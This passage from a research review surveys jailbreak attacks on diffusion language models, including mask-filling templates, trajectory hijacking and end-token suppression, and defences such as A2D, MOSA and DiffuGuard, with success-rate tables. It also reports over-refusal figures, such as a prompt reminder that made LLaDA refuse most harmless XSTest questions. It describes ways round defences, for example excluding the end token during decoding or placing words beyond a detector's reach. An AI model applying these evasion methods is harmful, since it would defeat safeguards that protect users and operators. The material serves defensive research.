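A more lenient judge is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the two teams found similar rates for DIJA on Dream without A2D. Jeung and colleagues reported 84.4 per cent on HarmBench, and Ma and colleagues reported an average of 80.3 per cent over three benchmarks. Their judges could still disagree about the unusual output of an A2D-trained model. When the model fills the gaps with [EOS], only the template's fixed words remain. One judge might score these words as an empty answer, while another might count headings on a harmful subject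 as partial compliance.

The templates probably differed too, because a language model writes new ones for each request. Answer length, decoding settings and the particular copy of the A2D-trained model could also have contributed. Having each team's judge score the other's outputs would show how much of the gap comes from judging.

MaskForge scored 85 per cent against Dream with A2D and averaged 80.0 per cent without it, so A2D seems to have given no protection against this attack. During A2D training, the model saw harmful answers with random words missing, and the remaining words often revealed the subject. MaskForge's templates contain little harmful wording, and the attack writes a new request to go with each one, so the model has less evidence of harm. When one attempt fails, the attack can try another structure. Jeung and colleagues' results suggest a similar weakness, since the attacks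 that worked best on A2D-trained models were PAIR and ReNeLLM, which both reword the request.

#### TrajHijack and silent refusals

TrajHijack, Singh's trajectory attack, succeeded on LLaDA 76.1 per cent of the time before A2D training and 89.9 per cent after it. With 159 requests, this difference is too large to be due to chance alone, provided that the other conditions were the same.

The proposed explanation is that an A2D-trained model refuses with [EOS], which leaves no words to contradict the phrase TrajHijack inserts. When TrajHijack replaces the opening of an ordinary refusal, later words can survive and turn the answer back into a refusal.

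This remains a conjecture, but it fits Singh's finding that the phrase alone worked only 5.7 per cent of the time on ordinary LLaDA. A direct test would be to insert the phrase into an A2D-trained model's answer without clearing anything. If missing refusal words explain the higher success rate, the phrase alone should work much more often than it did on ordinary LLaDA.

Jeung and colleagues' prefilling results also show that the absence of refusal words cannot by itself account for a rate of 89.9 per cent. Prefilling puts an agreeable opening into an answer that contains no refusal words, yet it succeeded on only 1.9 per cent of requests to LLaDA with A2D. The two experiments differed in timing, inserted phrases, answer lengths and judges, any of which could matter. Singh also gives a second, unexplained figure of 27.7 per cent for the attack on ordinary LLaDA, which makes the starting point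 more uncertain.

#### Interfering with the end marker

Jeung and colleagues also tested two attacks aimed at [EOS]. One added an instruction to ReNeLLM's prompts to give the longest possible answer, and the other added an instruction not to output [EOS]. Both made ReNeLLM less successful. On LLaDA with A2D, its success rate fell from 17.5 per cent to 13.1 per cent with the first instruction and 12.5 per cent with the second.

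These instructions leave the decoding software unchanged, but someone who runs an open model controls that software and could exclude [EOS] from the permitted tokens. If the classifier formula held exactly, this would undo the defence. In the earlier example, "milk" had a probability of 0.035, and all the tokens other than [EOS] had a combined probability of 0.05. Excluding [EOS] would raise the probability of "milk" to 0.035/0.05, which is the original 0.70. Jeung and colleagues believe that the suppression is spread more widely through the model than this, but instructions in the prompt can't establish that.

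### MOSA: refusals in the middle of the answer

In *Where to Start Alignment?* (AAAI, 2026), Xie, Song and Luo argue that developers should concentrate on the middle of the answer. They think an attacker who can only send prompts can influence the first words of an answer but can hardly reach the middle, so a refusal placed there is safer.

They based this on three experiments with LLaDA. In the first, they fixed a short phrase at different places in answers to 100 AdvBench requests, and success rose as the phrase moved from the first token to the 160th. In the second, they used gradient search to find prompts that would produce a chosen phrase, and succeeded 33 per cent of the time at the first token but only 2 per cent at the thirtieth. In the third, they recorded the order in which LLaDA filled positions and found that it was roughly left to right for both harmless and harmful prompts.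 They suggest that this order makes it hard for a prompt to control the middle of an answer directly.

Their defence is called MOSA, short for "Middle-tOken Safety Alignment". It uses reinforcement learning, but its reward comes from the model's own probabilities and not from a judge's score. For each harmful question, the software picks one safe sentence and one harmful continuation from prepared lists. It slides each of them along the window from the 20th to the 60th token and keeps the best fit:

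$$R = \max_k \log P(s^{+}\text{ at } k) \;-\; \max_k \log P(s^{-}\text{ at } k)$$

Here s⁺ is the safe sentence, s⁻ is the harmful continuation and k is the starting position. Suppose the recipe-declining model assigns a log-probability of −6 to "therefore I can't share this recipe" at its best position and −10 to "the next step is to fry". The reward is then 4. If training raises the first value to −3, the reward becomes 7. A separate penalty keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's to preserve its general ability.

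Each safe sentence ends with a token that closes the answer, so even if an attack produces a compliant opening, the answer should stop early.

Xie and colleagues trained LLaDA on 3,000 harmful questions from SORRY-Bench, a collection for testing refusals, which took about 12 minutes on two data-centre graphics processors. They then ran eight prompt-level attacks on AdvBench and HarmBench requests, with two judges. For comparison, they trained a second model in the same way but placed the refusal at the start of the answer. These are the lowest and highest success rates over all attacks, benchmarks and judges:

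| Training | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original LLaDA | 57.4% | 79.9% |
| Refusal at the start | 22.0% | 36.4% |
| MOSA | 2.2% | 14.7% |

The comparison with refusals at the start of the answer is the best evidence for the middle position, because the training was otherwise the same. MOSA was least effective against Avatar and Speakeasy, which disguise the harmful purpose of a request. Xie and colleagues changed three of the attacks to target the middle of the answer, and their success rates stayed between 3.8 and 5.1 per cent.

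Retraining lowered the model's scores slightly, from 69.8 to 68.3 in school mathematics, from 66.4 to 65.9 in general knowledge and from 32.8 to 30.4 in programming. Like the trial by Wen and colleagues, this one included no over-refusal test and used only harmful questions for training. Only the penalty for departing from the original model discourages the retrained model from refusing harmless questions.

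Xie and colleagues did not test MOSA against template attacks, and the reasoning behind MOSA does not apply to these attacks. Their first experiment shows that someone who can place fixed words in the answer region can reach the middle as easily as the start. A template could also fill much of the window from the 20th to the 60th token, leaving too little room for the safe sentence. MOSA is therefore a promising defence for a service that accepts only prompts, but there is no evidence that it would protect an open model or a service that accepts masks.

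### Recovery Alignment: refusing from a contaminated answer

Yamabe and Sakuma, who developed the anchoring attack, presented a defence called Recovery Alignment at ICLR 2026. According to Ma and colleagues' summary, it trains the model to recover safe behaviour from contaminated intermediate states, which are unfinished answers that already contain words from a harmful answer.

In a harmless version, training might start from an answer region that is masked except for "flour" and "milk". The model, which declines recipe requests, cannot remove those words, so it has to write a refusal that includes them, such as "You may have flour and milk, but I can't share recipes." Yamabe and Sakuma report that this kind of training substantially reduced the vulnerability with little effect on the model's ability, and also helped against ordinary jailbreaks.

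The method is suited to defending against trajectory attacks, which usually leave most of the answer masked. Templates with short gaps are harder to defend against, because a refusal in words needs several free positions close together. A2D's single-token refusal fits even the smallest gap. But if the proposed explanation for TrajHijack is right, A2D is weaker against trajectory attacks, because its refusal has no further words to make a later change harder.

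### Middle positions, every position or early steps

Developers retraining a model have to decide which part of the answer to concentrate on. MOSA trains on the middle, while A2D trains on every position and every stage of generation. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, argue that the earliest denoising steps matter most, wherever in the answer the tokens filled in at those steps appear. They changed the decoding rule instead of retraining the model, but their measurements are also relevant to what training should cover.

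They fixed the same phrase of agreement at different places in a 128-token answer before decoding began, using requests from StrongREJECT and Llama Guard 3 as the judge:

| Start of the phrase | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Token 1 | 93.9% | 74.1% |
| Token 16 | 71.9% | 31.6% |
| Token 32 | 51.1% | 20.5% |
| Token 64 | 38.3% | 5.1% |
| Token 96 | 29.7% | 5.1% |

The phrase had some effect at every position, which supports the idea that early commitments matter wherever they occur. But it worked best at the start and steadily less well at later positions, the reverse of what Xie and colleagues found.

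The choice of phrases probably explains much of the disagreement. Xie and colleagues used agreeable openings at the first token and phrases such as "The next step is" further on, which suit the middle of a response because they imply that instructions have already begun. Wang, Shi and colleagues used one phrase throughout, "Sure, here are the following steps:", which belongs at the beginning. Both results are consistent with the simpler rule that a phrase is most effective where it would normally occur. To separate the effect of wording from that of position, researchers would have to test both kinds of phrase at every position with the same judge.

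In a related test, fixing a refusal at the first token of LLaDA-Base, which has had no safety training, cut unsafe answers from 86.3 to 7.7 per cent. Fixing the same refusal at token 96 cut them only to 41.9 per cent. With no attacker present, the start is therefore the best place for a refusal. Xie and colleagues' results come from models under attack, when a refusal at the start can be the easiest to defeat because a prompt can influence that part of the answer most.

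#### How long the early steps matter

Wang, Shi and colleagues tested how long early commitments keep their influence. They let decoding run to a chosen step, then looked for "sorry" or "can't" among the model's top predictions. If either word was there, they committed it immediately. This reduced unsafe answers when done in the first few steps, but most of the benefit was gone after step 8 for the base models and by steps 16 to 32 for the safety-tuned ones.

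The method may explain part of that decline. The software intervened only when the model was already predicting a refusal word, and answers that are becoming harmful probably contain fewer such predictions at later steps. Late interventions may therefore have looked useless because they often did not happen.

They also found that a model can begin to predict a refusal and then drop it. In 98 per cent of LLaDA's unsafe answers, a refusal word was at some point the top prediction near the start of the answer, but the model committed one in only 4.1 per cent. The refusal signal lasted an average of 21.3 steps before a token was committed in safe answers, compared with 7.4 in unsafe ones. On this account, training would only need to make an existing tendency to refuse last longer.

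The 98 per cent figure is probably too high, however. The researchers chose the refusal words automatically, and Dream's list includes "really", "information" and "important", which are common in many kinds of answer. They removed words that also appeared in harmless answers, but the harmless prompts were programming tasks, where such words would seldom come up anyway. The difference in duration is more convincing, because it compares safe and unsafe answers using the same list.

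These measurements may also be weak evidence about template attacks. In the same paper, DIJA succeeded against the undefended models only 3.8 to 40.5 per cent of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, far below the rates that other teams report. Most of the safe answers under DIJA began with a standard apology, which should be difficult when fixed words already fill the start of the answer region. The models may have received the template as part of the prompt and written a separate answer, in which case the tests measured a weaker attack.

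#### What each account implies for training

The best place for safety training depends on what the attacker can control. If customers can send only prompts, MOSA's results support training on the middle of the answer, and the denoising measurements support strengthening refusals in the first steps. A model could do both by committing a refusal in the middle of its answer during those steps. If attackers can choose where to put fixed words and masks, training on one region leaves them free to use another. A2D is the only method here with strong results against template attacks on several models, although MaskForge shows that an adaptive attack can still succeed.

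Those results do not prove that A2D works because it covers every position. Its training differs from standard refusal training in that it exposes the model to partly masked harmful answers and replaces the worded refusal with [EOS]. Jeung and colleagues varied the refusal token but did not restrict the training to certain positions or masking rates. If A2D worked almost as well when trained only on heavily masked answers, that would support the early-step account. If it worked only with the full range, developers would have good reason to train on every position. A direct comparison would also have to test MOSA and Recovery Alignment against the same template attacks and measure how much each defence reduces performance on harmless infilling tasks.

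## Defences applied during generation

Operators can also defend a model without changing its weights, by adding to the prompt, altering the decoding software or limiting what users may send. These methods are cheaper than retraining, but they protect only a model that the operator runs, because someone who downloads LLaDA can leave them out.

### Instructions added to the prompt

Self-Reminder puts a short instruction before the user's request, telling the model to act responsibly and refuse anything harmful. Robust prompt optimisation replaces the hand-written instruction with a string of tokens found by search, chosen so that the model still refuses when an attacker alters the prompt. Both methods come from work on autoregressive models. Wen and colleagues found that neither did much against DIJA, and Ma and colleagues found that Self-Reminder barely affected MaskForge.

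*DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested Self-Reminder on four models with AdvBench requests. DIJA's success rate fell by less than two percentage points on every model and stayed above 97 per cent. PAD's success rate fell from 93.7 to 30.6 per cent on LLaDA and from 87.7 to 15.0 per cent on LLaDA-1.5. PAD's long gaps leave room for a refusal, which the reminder makes more likely, while DIJA's fuller sentences leave less room. This explanation doesn't account for the result on Dream, where PAD still succeeded 98.7 per cent of the time with the reminder.

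The reminder can also make a model less safe. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, measured its effect on three attacks against LLaDA, using JailbreakBench requests:

| Attack | No defence | Self-Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play script in the prompt | 32.7% | 63.7% |
| PAP, which rewords the request persuasively | 6.2% | 0.2% |
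| DIJA | 85.5% | 88.4% |
| Average | 41.4% | 50.7% |

Most of the rise comes from the role-play script, and Lee and colleagues do not explain why. The script tells the model to disregard earlier instructions, which could cancel the reminder but would not make the attack twice as successful as it was without one. On Dream, the average fell from 18.5 to 15.8 per cent.

Self-Reminder also made the models refuse far more harmless questions. LLaDA's refusal rate on XSTest rose from 11.5 to 84.6 per cent, and Dream's from 32.9 to 51.9 per cent. A service using this reminder with LLaDA would refuse most harmless questions that sound dangerous and still answer most DIJA prompts.

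### DiffuGuard

DiffuGuard, which Li and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, changes how the decoding software chooses and revises tokens. Its design is based on an analysis of how LLaDA behaves within and between denoising steps.

In a single generation step, a disguised harmful request can make refusal words likely at some positions and words of agreement likely at others. LLaDA keeps its most confident predictions, so if "sure" scores slightly higher than "sorry", it may keep "sure" and turn "sorry" back into a mask. When Li and colleagues chose the tokens to keep at random instead, attack success fell by about ten points on WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests disguised with jailbreak tactics. The text also got worse, as measured by perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability.

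Tokens committed at early steps influence those generated later. Li and colleagues forced the word "Sorry" into the first position of LLaDA's answer at different points in a 64-step run. Inserting it at the start cut attack success by 24.3 points, and later insertions helped less. Wang, Shi and colleagues similarly found that committing refusal words helped less at later steps. Half the answer is already in place by step 32, so a late insertion also has less text left to influence.

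#### Randomised remasking

DiffuGuard adds randomness to the choice of tokens and reduces it as generation proceeds. Each prediction gets the score

$$\text{score}_i = (1-\alpha_n)\,c_i + \alpha_n R_i \qquad \alpha_n = \alpha_0\left(1-\frac{n-1}{N-1}\right)$$

Here c is the model's confidence in the prediction at position i, R is a random number between 0 and 1, n is the current step and N is the total number of steps. The software keeps the predictions with the highest scores. The starting weight α₀ was 0.3 for most models and 0.7 for Dream.

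Suppose the model that declines recipes predicts "Mix" with confidence 0.90 at one position and "sorry" with 0.80 at another, and the random numbers for those positions are 0.2 and 0.6. At the first step, with α at 0.3, "Mix" scores 0.69 and "sorry" 0.74, so "sorry" ranks higher. Halfway through, when α is about 0.15, the same random numbers would give "Mix" 0.80 and "sorry" 0.77, so "Mix" would rank higher, as it does by confidence alone.

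#### Audit and repair

The other part of DiffuGuard checks whether a template has changed the model's reaction to a request. Before generation, the software runs the bare request through the model and averages the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally for each token. It does the same for the full prompt, including the template, at the first denoising step. It then compares the two averages, h₀ and h₁:

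$$\text{divergence} = 1 - \frac{h_0 \cdot h_1}{\lVert h_0\rVert\,\lVert h_1\rVert}$$

The divergence is zero when the two averages point in the same direction. If it reaches 0.1, the software repairs the first block of the answer after the model has written it. It masks 90 per cent of the block's tokens at random and has the model refill them in eight extra steps. The model cannot put a removed token back in its old position. If "flour" was masked, for example, the model must choose another word there, but it could still choose "oats" or put "flour" one place further on.

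In the main tests on the LLaDA models, the first block was the whole 128-token answer. A repair therefore rewrote about 115 tokens in eight steps, or about 14 per step, compared with two per step in the original run. Choosing so many tokens at once makes them less likely to fit together.

The check also assumes that the request and the template are already separated in the prompt, but an attacker could mix the two. The formula doesn't measure harm, so a request for an opening-hours notice with the template "The museum opens at [MASK] and closes at six" might also produce a high divergence. Li and colleagues tested for false alarms with 500 harmless requests written by GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but these were ordinary queries, not infilling tasks.

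#### Results in the original tests

DiffuGuard alone reduced average attack success from 47.9 to 27.8 per cent over four models and six sets of attacks. Combining it with Self-Reminder reduced the average to 14.7 per cent.

| Model | Average, no defence | Average, DiffuGuard | Average, both | DIJA, no defence | DIJA, DiffuGuard | DIJA, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 47.1% | 31.1% | 17.5% | 98.7% | 51.9% | 39.0% |
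| LLaDA-1.5 | 46.7% | 32.0% | 13.4% | 97.9% | 51.5% | 19.0% |
| Dream | 34.9% | 7.6% | 9.4% | 99.2% | 6.9% | 14.3% |
| MMaDA | 62.7% | 40.4% | 18.3% | 98.9% | 53.9% | 39.2% |

The averages include attacks that failed even without a defence. GCG had a success rate of zero on three of the four undefended models, because Li and colleagues had optimised its added string on an autoregressive model. The combined defence includes the reminder that made LLaDA refuse most of XSTest in Lee and colleagues' tests, so its low attack success rates may come with heavy over-refusal.

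Audit and repair provides nearly all the protection against mask attacks. Without it, DIJA succeeded against LLaDA 98.1 per cent of the time, even with randomised remasking. Removing only the randomised remasking left DIJA's success rate at 51.9 per cent and raised PAD's from 59.6 to 63.1 per cent. PAD's success rate on LLaDA was 88.1 per cent when 75 per cent of tokens were masked for repair, but 30.8 per cent when 95 per cent were masked, so the defence seems to work mainly by discarding almost the whole answer.

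Li and colleagues report negligible slowing and no significant loss in general knowledge, mathematics or programming. Increasing randomness by raising α₀ from 0.3 to 0.9 on LLaDA cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 21.0 to 13.4 per cent, but it also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 71.7 to 67.3 per cent.

#### Retests by other teams

Later tests found that DiffuGuard gave much weaker protection on LLaDA. The table shows DIJA's success rate without and with DiffuGuard, including results from *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (Yusuf, Jiang and Park, 2026), which compared DiffuGuard with its own defence.

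| Tests | LLaDA, without | LLaDA, with | Dream, without | Dream, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, AdvBench | 98.7% | 51.9% | 99.2% | 6.9% |
| Yusuf and colleagues, AdvBench | 83.1% | 74.6% | 84.6% | 6.0% |
| Yusuf and colleagues, HarmBench | 53.5% | 54.0% | 56.2% | 51.5% |
| Lee and colleagues, HarmBench | 86.4% | 78.1% | 46.5% | 64.3% |

Lee and colleagues divided each answer into blocks of 32 tokens. DiffuGuard repairs only the first block, so three quarters of each answer went unrepaired, which may explain part of their result for LLaDA. Block size can't explain the results of Yusuf and colleagues, who used 128-token blocks as in the original tests.

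The low rates on Dream may partly reflect unreadable output. When Lee and colleagues tested DIJA on Dream with DiffuGuard, between 84 and 91 per cent of the answers were broken, meaning they were empty, repeated tokens or contained non-English characters. Their judges still counted more than half of the answers as harmful, so the rate is a poor measure of safety when most of the text is broken.

The two teams also disagree sharply about how much DiffuGuard reduces a model's ability. Lee and colleagues found that it cut LLaDA's GSM8K accuracy from 82.5 to 12.7 per cent. A mathematics question has no template, so the audit should find no divergence and leave the answer unchanged. In their version, the audit may have triggered repair on ordinary questions, which would ruin a calculation by rewriting most of the first block in eight steps. Counting how often repair ran on GSM8K would show whether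 this happened.

### Adaptive steering and remasking

Lee and colleagues' own defence checks the model's hidden states for signs of harm throughout generation. In a preliminary study of LLaDA, they found that the signal was weak in early steps, stronger later, and tended to persist. In successful jailbreaks, 80 per cent of the committed tokens that looked risky still looked risky 32 steps later. The defence therefore adjusts the strength of its intervention at each step and reopens committed tokens when necessary.

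The method uses two directions in the model's hidden-state space, both calculated from WildJailbreak examples. The risk direction is the average difference between the model's states for harmful and harmless prompts when the answer is blank. The steering direction is the difference between the model's states for a refusal and for a harmful answer to the same request, averaged over versions with 30 to 80 per cent of the tokens masked.

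At each step, the software measures how far the current state lies along the risk direction. This gives a score s, which sets the strength of the intervention g:

$$g = \text{clip}\left(\frac{s-\tau}{\delta},\,0,\,1\right) \qquad h_j \leftarrow h_j + g\,\alpha\,r\,v$$

The threshold τ is the score at which steering starts, and δ sets how quickly it reaches full strength. "Clip" limits the result to between 0 and 1. The software then adds the steering direction v, scaled by the constants α and r, to the state h at each masked position j. The threshold for LLaDA is 7, so if δ were 2, a score of 6 would cause no steering, 8 would cause half-strength steering, and 9 or more would cause full-strength steering.

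After the model finishes the first 32-token block, a small classifier with about 4,000 parameters estimates from the hidden states whether the answer is unsafe. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software masks the whole block and 80 per cent of the prompt. The model then refills the masked positions with steering still active.

#### What the method changes

The average success rate on LLaDA with HarmBench requests fell from 50.4 to 24.9 per cent. DIJA accounts for most of what remains:

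| Attack on HarmBench requests | LLaDA, no defence | LLaDA, defended | Dream, no defence | Dream, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play script | 51.2% | 2.4% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| PAP | 13.6% | 8.1% | 16.8% | 12.7% |
| DIJA | 86.4% | 64.1% | 46.5% | 44.5% |
| Average | 50.4% | 24.9% | 21.3% | 19.3% |

Each published rate is the mean of the rates from two judge models, which disagree widely on Dream. For JailbreakBench requests with no defence, Llama Guard 4 classified 64.3 per cent of Dream's answers to DIJA attacks as unsafe, while gpt-oss-20b, a general language model given the StrongREJECT instructions, classified 7.3 per cent as harmful. The published average of 35.8 per cent is far from both results.

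Masking the prompt was essential. On LLaDA with JailbreakBench requests, the full method reduced DIJA's success rate from 85.5 to 63.4 per cent, but only to 82.0 per cent without prompt masking. Steering and rewriting the answer therefore achieved little while the attacker's words stayed in place. This fits the explanation that a template's fixed words keep the answer on its subject, since masking the prompt presumably removes them.

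This remedy is drastic because the model also loses most of the user's request. If someone asks how many eggs are needed for twelve pancakes and the detector fires by mistake, the model may receive only "how", "eggs" and "for" and fill in the rest with made-up content. Refusals on XSTest rose only from 11.5 to 13.8 per cent for LLaDA and fell for Dream, but the benchmark does not measure whether the answer fits the question.

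LLaDA's GSM8K accuracy fell from 82.5 to 73.0 per cent. If every false alarm led to a wrong answer, false alarms on about one in nine of the questions it would otherwise have solved could explain the drop. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, hardly changed, so false alarms would have to be much rarer there.

Checking the first block once increased computation by 19.5 per cent over undefended generation. Checking every block increased it by 39.4 per cent and cut DIJA's success rate by a further seven percentage points. Checking later was less effective. On Dream, DIJA succeeded 59.3 per cent of the time when the detector ran a quarter of the way through generation and 76 per cent when it ran at the end.

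### The Safety-Aware Denoiser

Yusuf and colleagues steer the model with examples of text to avoid and need no trained detector. Their Safety-Aware Denoiser, presented at ICML 2026, adapts a method for image generation. It starts from an exact relation between three predictions:

$$\text{safe prediction} = p + \beta\,(p-u)$$

Here p is the model's ordinary prediction, u is the prediction it would make if the finished text had to come from the unsafe part of the training data, and β grows as the unfinished answer becomes more like unsafe text. Subtracting u moves the prediction away from unsafe text.

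Nobody can list all the unsafe text in the training data, so the software estimates u from about 1,000 reference texts. It gives more weight to references that match the words already in the answer. Under the exact rule, a single mismatched word would rule out a reference, and within a few steps none would be left, so Yusuf and colleagues allow mismatches at a penalty. They also apply the correction by multiplication, which keeps every probability positive:

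$$p' \propto p\left(\frac{p}{u}\right)^{\beta}$$

Suppose a developer wants to stop a model from giving recipes and uses recipes as the references. At one position, the model gives "milk" a probability of 0.6 and "sorry" 0.4, while the references give 0.8 and 0.2. With β at 1, the corrected probabilities are 0.36 for "milk" and 0.64 for "sorry". The references apply separately at each position, so a recipe with "milk" as its tenth word discourages that word only at the tenth position.

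In the jailbreak tests, the correction ran during roughly the first 19 of 64 steps. The references were answers that a LLaMA model had written to HarmBench requests, so results on HarmBench itself could be flattering. These are attack success rates on WildJailbreak requests, as judged by HarmBench's classifier:

| Model | DIJA, no defence | DIJA, defended | PAD, no defence | PAD, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
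| LLaDA | 59.5% | 57.4% | 45.6% | 29.6% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 64.3% | 62.8% | 43.6% | 29.0% |
| Dream | 61.7% | 54.8% | 15.4% | 14.8% |

The defence reduces PAD's success by about a third on the LLaDA models but has little effect on DIJA. Yusuf and colleagues suggest that it works best against attacks that depend on the model's early choices. The correction can change those choices but not the attacker's fixed words, and DIJA supplies many more of these than PAD does. The table shows the best-performing setting for each case, so an operator who had to choose a setting in advance would probably get slightly worse results.

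In tests by Yusuf and colleagues, the method cut LLaDA's refusal rate from 87.4 to 6.6 per cent on WildJailbreak prompts given without a template, yet attack success stayed close to 4 per cent. The model apparently stopped declining outright and wrote about the subject without giving harmful help. On several benchmarks, Llama Guard 3 rated more of these answers unsafe. Yusuf and colleagues attribute this mainly to the change in style, but acknowledge that only human raters could rule out a real loss of safety. The references may partly explain the fall in refusals. If some of the LLaMA answers were refusals, steering away from them would also discourage refusing.

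Generation slows as more steps use the correction. In 256-step runs on LLaDA, output speed fell by 18 per cent with 64 corrected steps and by 37 per cent with 192. The number of references hardly affected speed. On MDLM, a smaller masked diffusion model, harmless answers stayed about as close in meaning to reference answers as they were without the correction. This is weak evidence about the effect on mathematics or programming, where one wrong token can spoil an answer.

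The original relation is exact, but Yusuf and colleagues say the working version is "not a safety certificate" because it relies on so many approximations.

### Detecting changes between steps

The defences described so far do not check whether someone has edited the unfinished answer, as TrajHijack does. Singh tested two ways to detect such edits, using 50 attacked runs on LLaDA.

The simplest defence is to count masks. The number of masks never rises in normal generation, so an increase would reveal tampering. This caught only 7 of the 50 attacks. TrajHijack immediately refills most of the positions it clears, and positions that the model fills in the same step can hide the remaining increase. Singh attributes the mask count to DiffuGuard, but the method that Li and colleagues describe compares hidden states rather than counting masks.

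The better check records the model's top predictions at a chosen step and compares them with the text that follows. If more than half of the positions at the start of the answer differ, it raises an alarm. It caught all 50 attacks, with a reported false-alarm rate of zero.

Fifty successes out of 50 are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 93 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The false-alarm result is weaker evidence, because the paper's main text does not give the number of undisturbed runs. If there were also 50, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 7 per cent. Undisturbed runs are also an easy test. Committed tokens stay the same when nobody edits them, so the start of the answer should match the earlier predictions almost by definition.

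Singh does not report trying the check on legitimate edits, which would be a harder test. Suppose a writing tool shows a draft letter during generation and the user changes its opening from "Dear Mr Hansen, thank you for your letter" to "Hi Lars, great to hear from you". Most of the leading positions would no longer match, so the check would probably raise an alarm. DiffuGuard's repairs, Lee and colleagues' remasking, and models that revise their own words could also trigger it. An operator would need to log authorised changes and exclude them from the comparison.

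Singh argues that an attacker cannot evade the check, because a phrase of agreement cannot match predictions of refusal. That holds for the positions the software compares, but an attacker could leave the opening unchanged and insert words later in the answer. In tests by Wang, Shi and colleagues, a phrase of agreement still had some effect when inserted in the middle of the answer, although they inserted it before any refusal had formed. Template attacks would also pass the check, because their fixed words are in place before there are any predictions to compare.

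A service needs this check only if it accepts edited drafts, and none of the commercial services described earlier documents a way to submit them.

### Restrictions at the interface

A company that runs a diffusion model can also restrict customers' inputs and screen the model's outputs. Li, Lee, Yusuf and their colleagues did not compare their methods with removing mask tokens from prompts or limiting infilling, but earlier experiments show roughly how well these two restrictions would work.

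#### Removing mask tokens

A service can pass any "[MASK]" that a customer types to the model as ordinary characters, so that the model receives a bracketed word instead of a gap. DIJA should then fail, since its frame without masks works no better than asking directly. The restriction would barely affect a plain chat service, but customers could no longer ask the model to fill in a form or rewrite the middle of a letter. It would not stop context nesting, which uses no masks.

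#### Restricting infilling

A service that sells infilling could insert the masks itself and allow only one gap per request. This would weaken DIJA but not stop it, as Wen and colleagues' tests with a single gap showed. The service could also allow only very short gaps, which would leave less room for harmful instructions. Both limits would hurt legitimate users, since an invoice needs a separate gap for each field and a rewritten paragraph needs a long one.

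#### Screening prompts by perplexity

A perplexity filter rejects text to which a separate language model assigns too low a probability. Templates full of masks are improbable under such a model, but the filter's measured effect varies widely between tests. Li and colleagues used a filter that scored the prompt and found that DIJA's success rate against LLaDA on AdvBench fell only from 98.7 to 90.2 per cent. Yusuf and colleagues measured a fall from 83.1 to 22.3 per cent on the same benchmark.

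Yusuf and colleagues' results also vary strangely between models. On HarmBench, the filter cut DIJA's success from 53.5 to 9.5 per cent on LLaDA but only from 56.2 to 56.0 per cent on Dream. A filter that scored only the prompts should reject similar templates for either model. As they describe it, the filter can score the prompt, the answer or both, so it may have been rejecting LLaDA's answers. A filter strict enough to stop templates might also reject the museum notice, and neither team reports a test on harmless infilling.

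#### Classifying finished answers

An output filter checks the finished answer and blocks it if it looks harmful. The check doesn't depend on how the attacker obtained the text, so one filter could cover template attacks, trajectory attacks and prompt-level jailbreaks.

Lee and colleagues did not test a filter that blocks unsafe answers, but the results from their two judge models allow a rough estimate of its effect. When DIJA attacked undefended LLaDA with HarmBench requests, Llama Guard 4 classified 84.6 per cent of the answers as unsafe and gpt-oss-20b classified 88.1 per cent as harmful. A filter that blocked every answer Llama Guard classified as unsafe would have let 15.4 per cent through. Between 3.5 and 15.4 per cent of all answers would have both passed the filter and been classified as harmful by gpt-oss. Across all three benchmarks, the upper limit ranges from 11 to 22 per cent.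 With Lee and colleagues' own defence and no filter, gpt-oss classified 62 to 69 per cent of answers as harmful.

By this estimate, an ordinary output filter would stop more DIJA answers than any of the decoding defences tested on LLaDA. The estimate assumes that attackers do not adapt, but they could ask for answers in code or in another language, or search for templates whose results the filter misses, as MaskForge does with its own judge. The estimate also leaves out false alarms on harmless answers.

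In the closest direct test, Yusuf and colleagues had MDLM write eight answers to each of 100 toxic prompts and kept a safe one where possible. The share of unsafe results fell only from 42 to 38 per cent, and the run took two hours instead of 15 minutes. If the answers to each prompt had varied independently, at least one of the eight would nearly always have been safe. Either some prompts led to unsafe text almost every time, or the selection missed many unsafe answers. A filter that blocks answers does not have the first problem, because it needs no safe alternative.

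Filtering runs a second model on every request and delays delivery until the check is complete. A service that streams drafts, as Inception's does, would have to check each draft before showing it or hold the text back until the end. An operator who can retrain the model can instead use A2D's [EOS] probability as a signal during generation, which takes less compute.
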